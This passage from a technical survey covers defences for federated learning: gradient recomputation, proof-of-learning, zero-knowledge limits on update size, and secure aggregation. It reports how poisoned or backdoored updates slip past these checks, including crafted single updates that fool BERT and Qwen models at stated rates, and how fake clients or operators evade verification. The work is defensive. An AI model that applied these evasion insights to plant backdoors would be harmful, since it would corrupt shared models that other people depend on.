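A verifier can also recompute some of the training and compare the results. *OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this for federated learning without exposing the clients' data. Each client commits to its data before training and to its gradient in every round. The system then picks some gradients at random, and a committee recomputes them using secure multi-party computation, in which each member holds only a share of the data that is meaningless on its own.

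The committee rounds numbers differently from a graphics processor, so the two gradients never match exactly. Su and colleagues measured the usual difference over 100 honest steps, added a safety margin to set a tolerance, and rejected any gradient outside it. In tests on models with up to 600 million parameters, no forged gradient succeeded, including those designed to stay within the tolerance, and the committee rejected no honest ones.

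Those tests assumed the committee checked every gradient. Su and colleagues estimate that checking only 1% would take about 19 seconds for five clients training a tiny network for 1,000 rounds, compared with 32 minutes for recomputing everything and 3.4 hours for zero-knowledge proofs. However, the figures come from different hardware.

If each round has a 1% chance of being checked, a client that cheats in 100 rounds has a 63% chance of being caught (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), but one that cheats once will probably escape, as it would in a central run. This is a serious weakness against model replacement, which needs only one round. A client that fails a check loses a deposit, but Su and colleagues calculated the deposit for a client that skips work to save money, and an attacker who wanted the backdoor badly enough would risk losing it.

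Proof-of-learning applies the same idea to a complete training run. The trainer periodically saves the model and records the data used between saves, and a verifier recomputes some of the training between saves. The verifier again has to tolerate small numerical differences, and published attacks exploit this tolerance to produce convincing records with less work than honest training. Xia and colleagues class proof-of-learning among the methods that give statistical rather than cryptographic guarantees.

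### Trusted hardware and limits on updates

Some processors have a protected area that can run approved code and sign a statement of what it ran. This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but the verifier has to trust the manufacturer and the design of the protected area. A flaw in either could let an attacker forge updates again.

Zero-knowledge proofs take less computation if they show only that an update is within certain limits, whatever computation produced it. In *RoFL* (2021), clients prove that their hidden updates do not exceed a set length. This stops a client from multiplying its update to overwhelm the average, but a short update can still be harmful. Su and colleagues crafted single updates to make a model get a prediction wrong while passing a length check like RoFL's. At the most effective strength, 90.5% succeeded on a small image classifier, 33.5% on the language model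 BERT and 7% on a newer Qwen model. Without any check, the figures were 100%, 90% and 35%.

### Filtering updates that the server can't see

Secure aggregation shows the server only the total of the clients' updates, because individual updates can reveal something about a client's examples. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) describes the original method, in which each pair of clients agrees on a random number that one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

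Suppose clients A, B and C have the updates 2, 3 and 7. Each pair shares a random number, which is 50 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 90 for B and C. A sends 2 + 50 + 20 = 72, B sends 3 − 50 + 90 = 43, and C sends 7 − 20 − 90 = −103. The total is 12, as it would be without the random numbers. If C replaces its 7 with 1,000, the total becomes 1,005, and the server can't tell which client caused the jump.

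This conflicts with robust aggregation, which has to compare the updates. *Giskard* (2026) calls the tension fundamental. Cryptography can compare hidden numbers, but doing so takes a lot of computation. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, explain that the calculation has to take the same steps whatever the numbers are, because a shortcut would reveal something about them. Sorting thousands of hidden values for every parameter, as the median requires, is therefore very slow.

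Several systems combine hidden updates with some filtering:

- In *EIFFeL* (2021), the designer can choose any test of validity, and the system removes updates that fail. RoFL can only detect a bad update and abandon the round. As *Armadillo* (2025) explains, each EIFFeL client divides its update into secret shares and sends them to all the other clients, who check it together. This requires far more communication than RoFL.
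- *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) presents RiseFL, which saves work by using a probabilistic check and also supports robust aggregation. In Su and colleagues' test, however, a version of its rule let through 98% of the crafted updates on the small image classifier.
- In *ByzSFL* (2025), the clients do the filtering. The server sends them a reference gradient computed on its own validation data. Each client calculates how much weight its update deserves by comparison, encrypts the weighted update and proves that it did the calculation correctly. An attacker also receives the reference gradient, which could help in designing an update that earns a high weight.

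Proofs of training would ease the conflict, because the server would no longer need filters to catch forged updates, though it would still need them to guard against false data. In the tests in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, the plain average, the median and a length limit accepted every poisoned update, while FLTrust limited the drop in the model's ability to detect the targeted anomalies to at most 2 percentage points. An operator could accept a plain average, which works with secure aggregation, when attackers can change only labels and clients' data are very uneven, as in the case Peng and colleagues studied.

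### False data, fake clients and dishonest operators

Su and colleagues' system catches a client that changes a label after committing to its data, but not one that changes it beforehand. A full zero-knowledge proof has the same limit. Some systems can't make clients commit to all their data before training. A phone keyboard, for example, has to learn from what people type each day. If clients can add new data in every round, an attacker can adapt that data to the current model, and the better stability guarantee for data poisoning no longer applies.

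Proofs of training would stop fake clients that send arbitrary vectors. MPAF and PoisonedFL depend on such vectors, and an attacker would struggle to find data that produced them. But a fake client can train correctly on invented data and prove it. Mozaffari and colleagues describe a hybrid attacker that generates realistic images for fake clients, and it would have little trouble passing. The proofs would require more computation from each fake client, but also from each honest one.

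The operator can cheat too. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *zkFL* that a malicious server could discard or replace clients' updates, or add fake clients. They have the server prove in every round that it aggregated the updates correctly. Lesaignoux and colleagues extend this to filtering, so the server also proves that it excluded outliers by the published rule and combined the rest correctly. It can produce the proof within minutes at the scale they tested. The proof hides how many clients the server rejected, which gives attackers less feedback for refining their updates, but the server still sees every update.

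A proof of correct aggregation covers the updates from all registered clients, whether or not those clients are genuine. An operator who controls registration could enrol fake clients, give them poisoned data and still produce valid proofs in every round. To prevent this, someone other than the operator would have to decide who can join.
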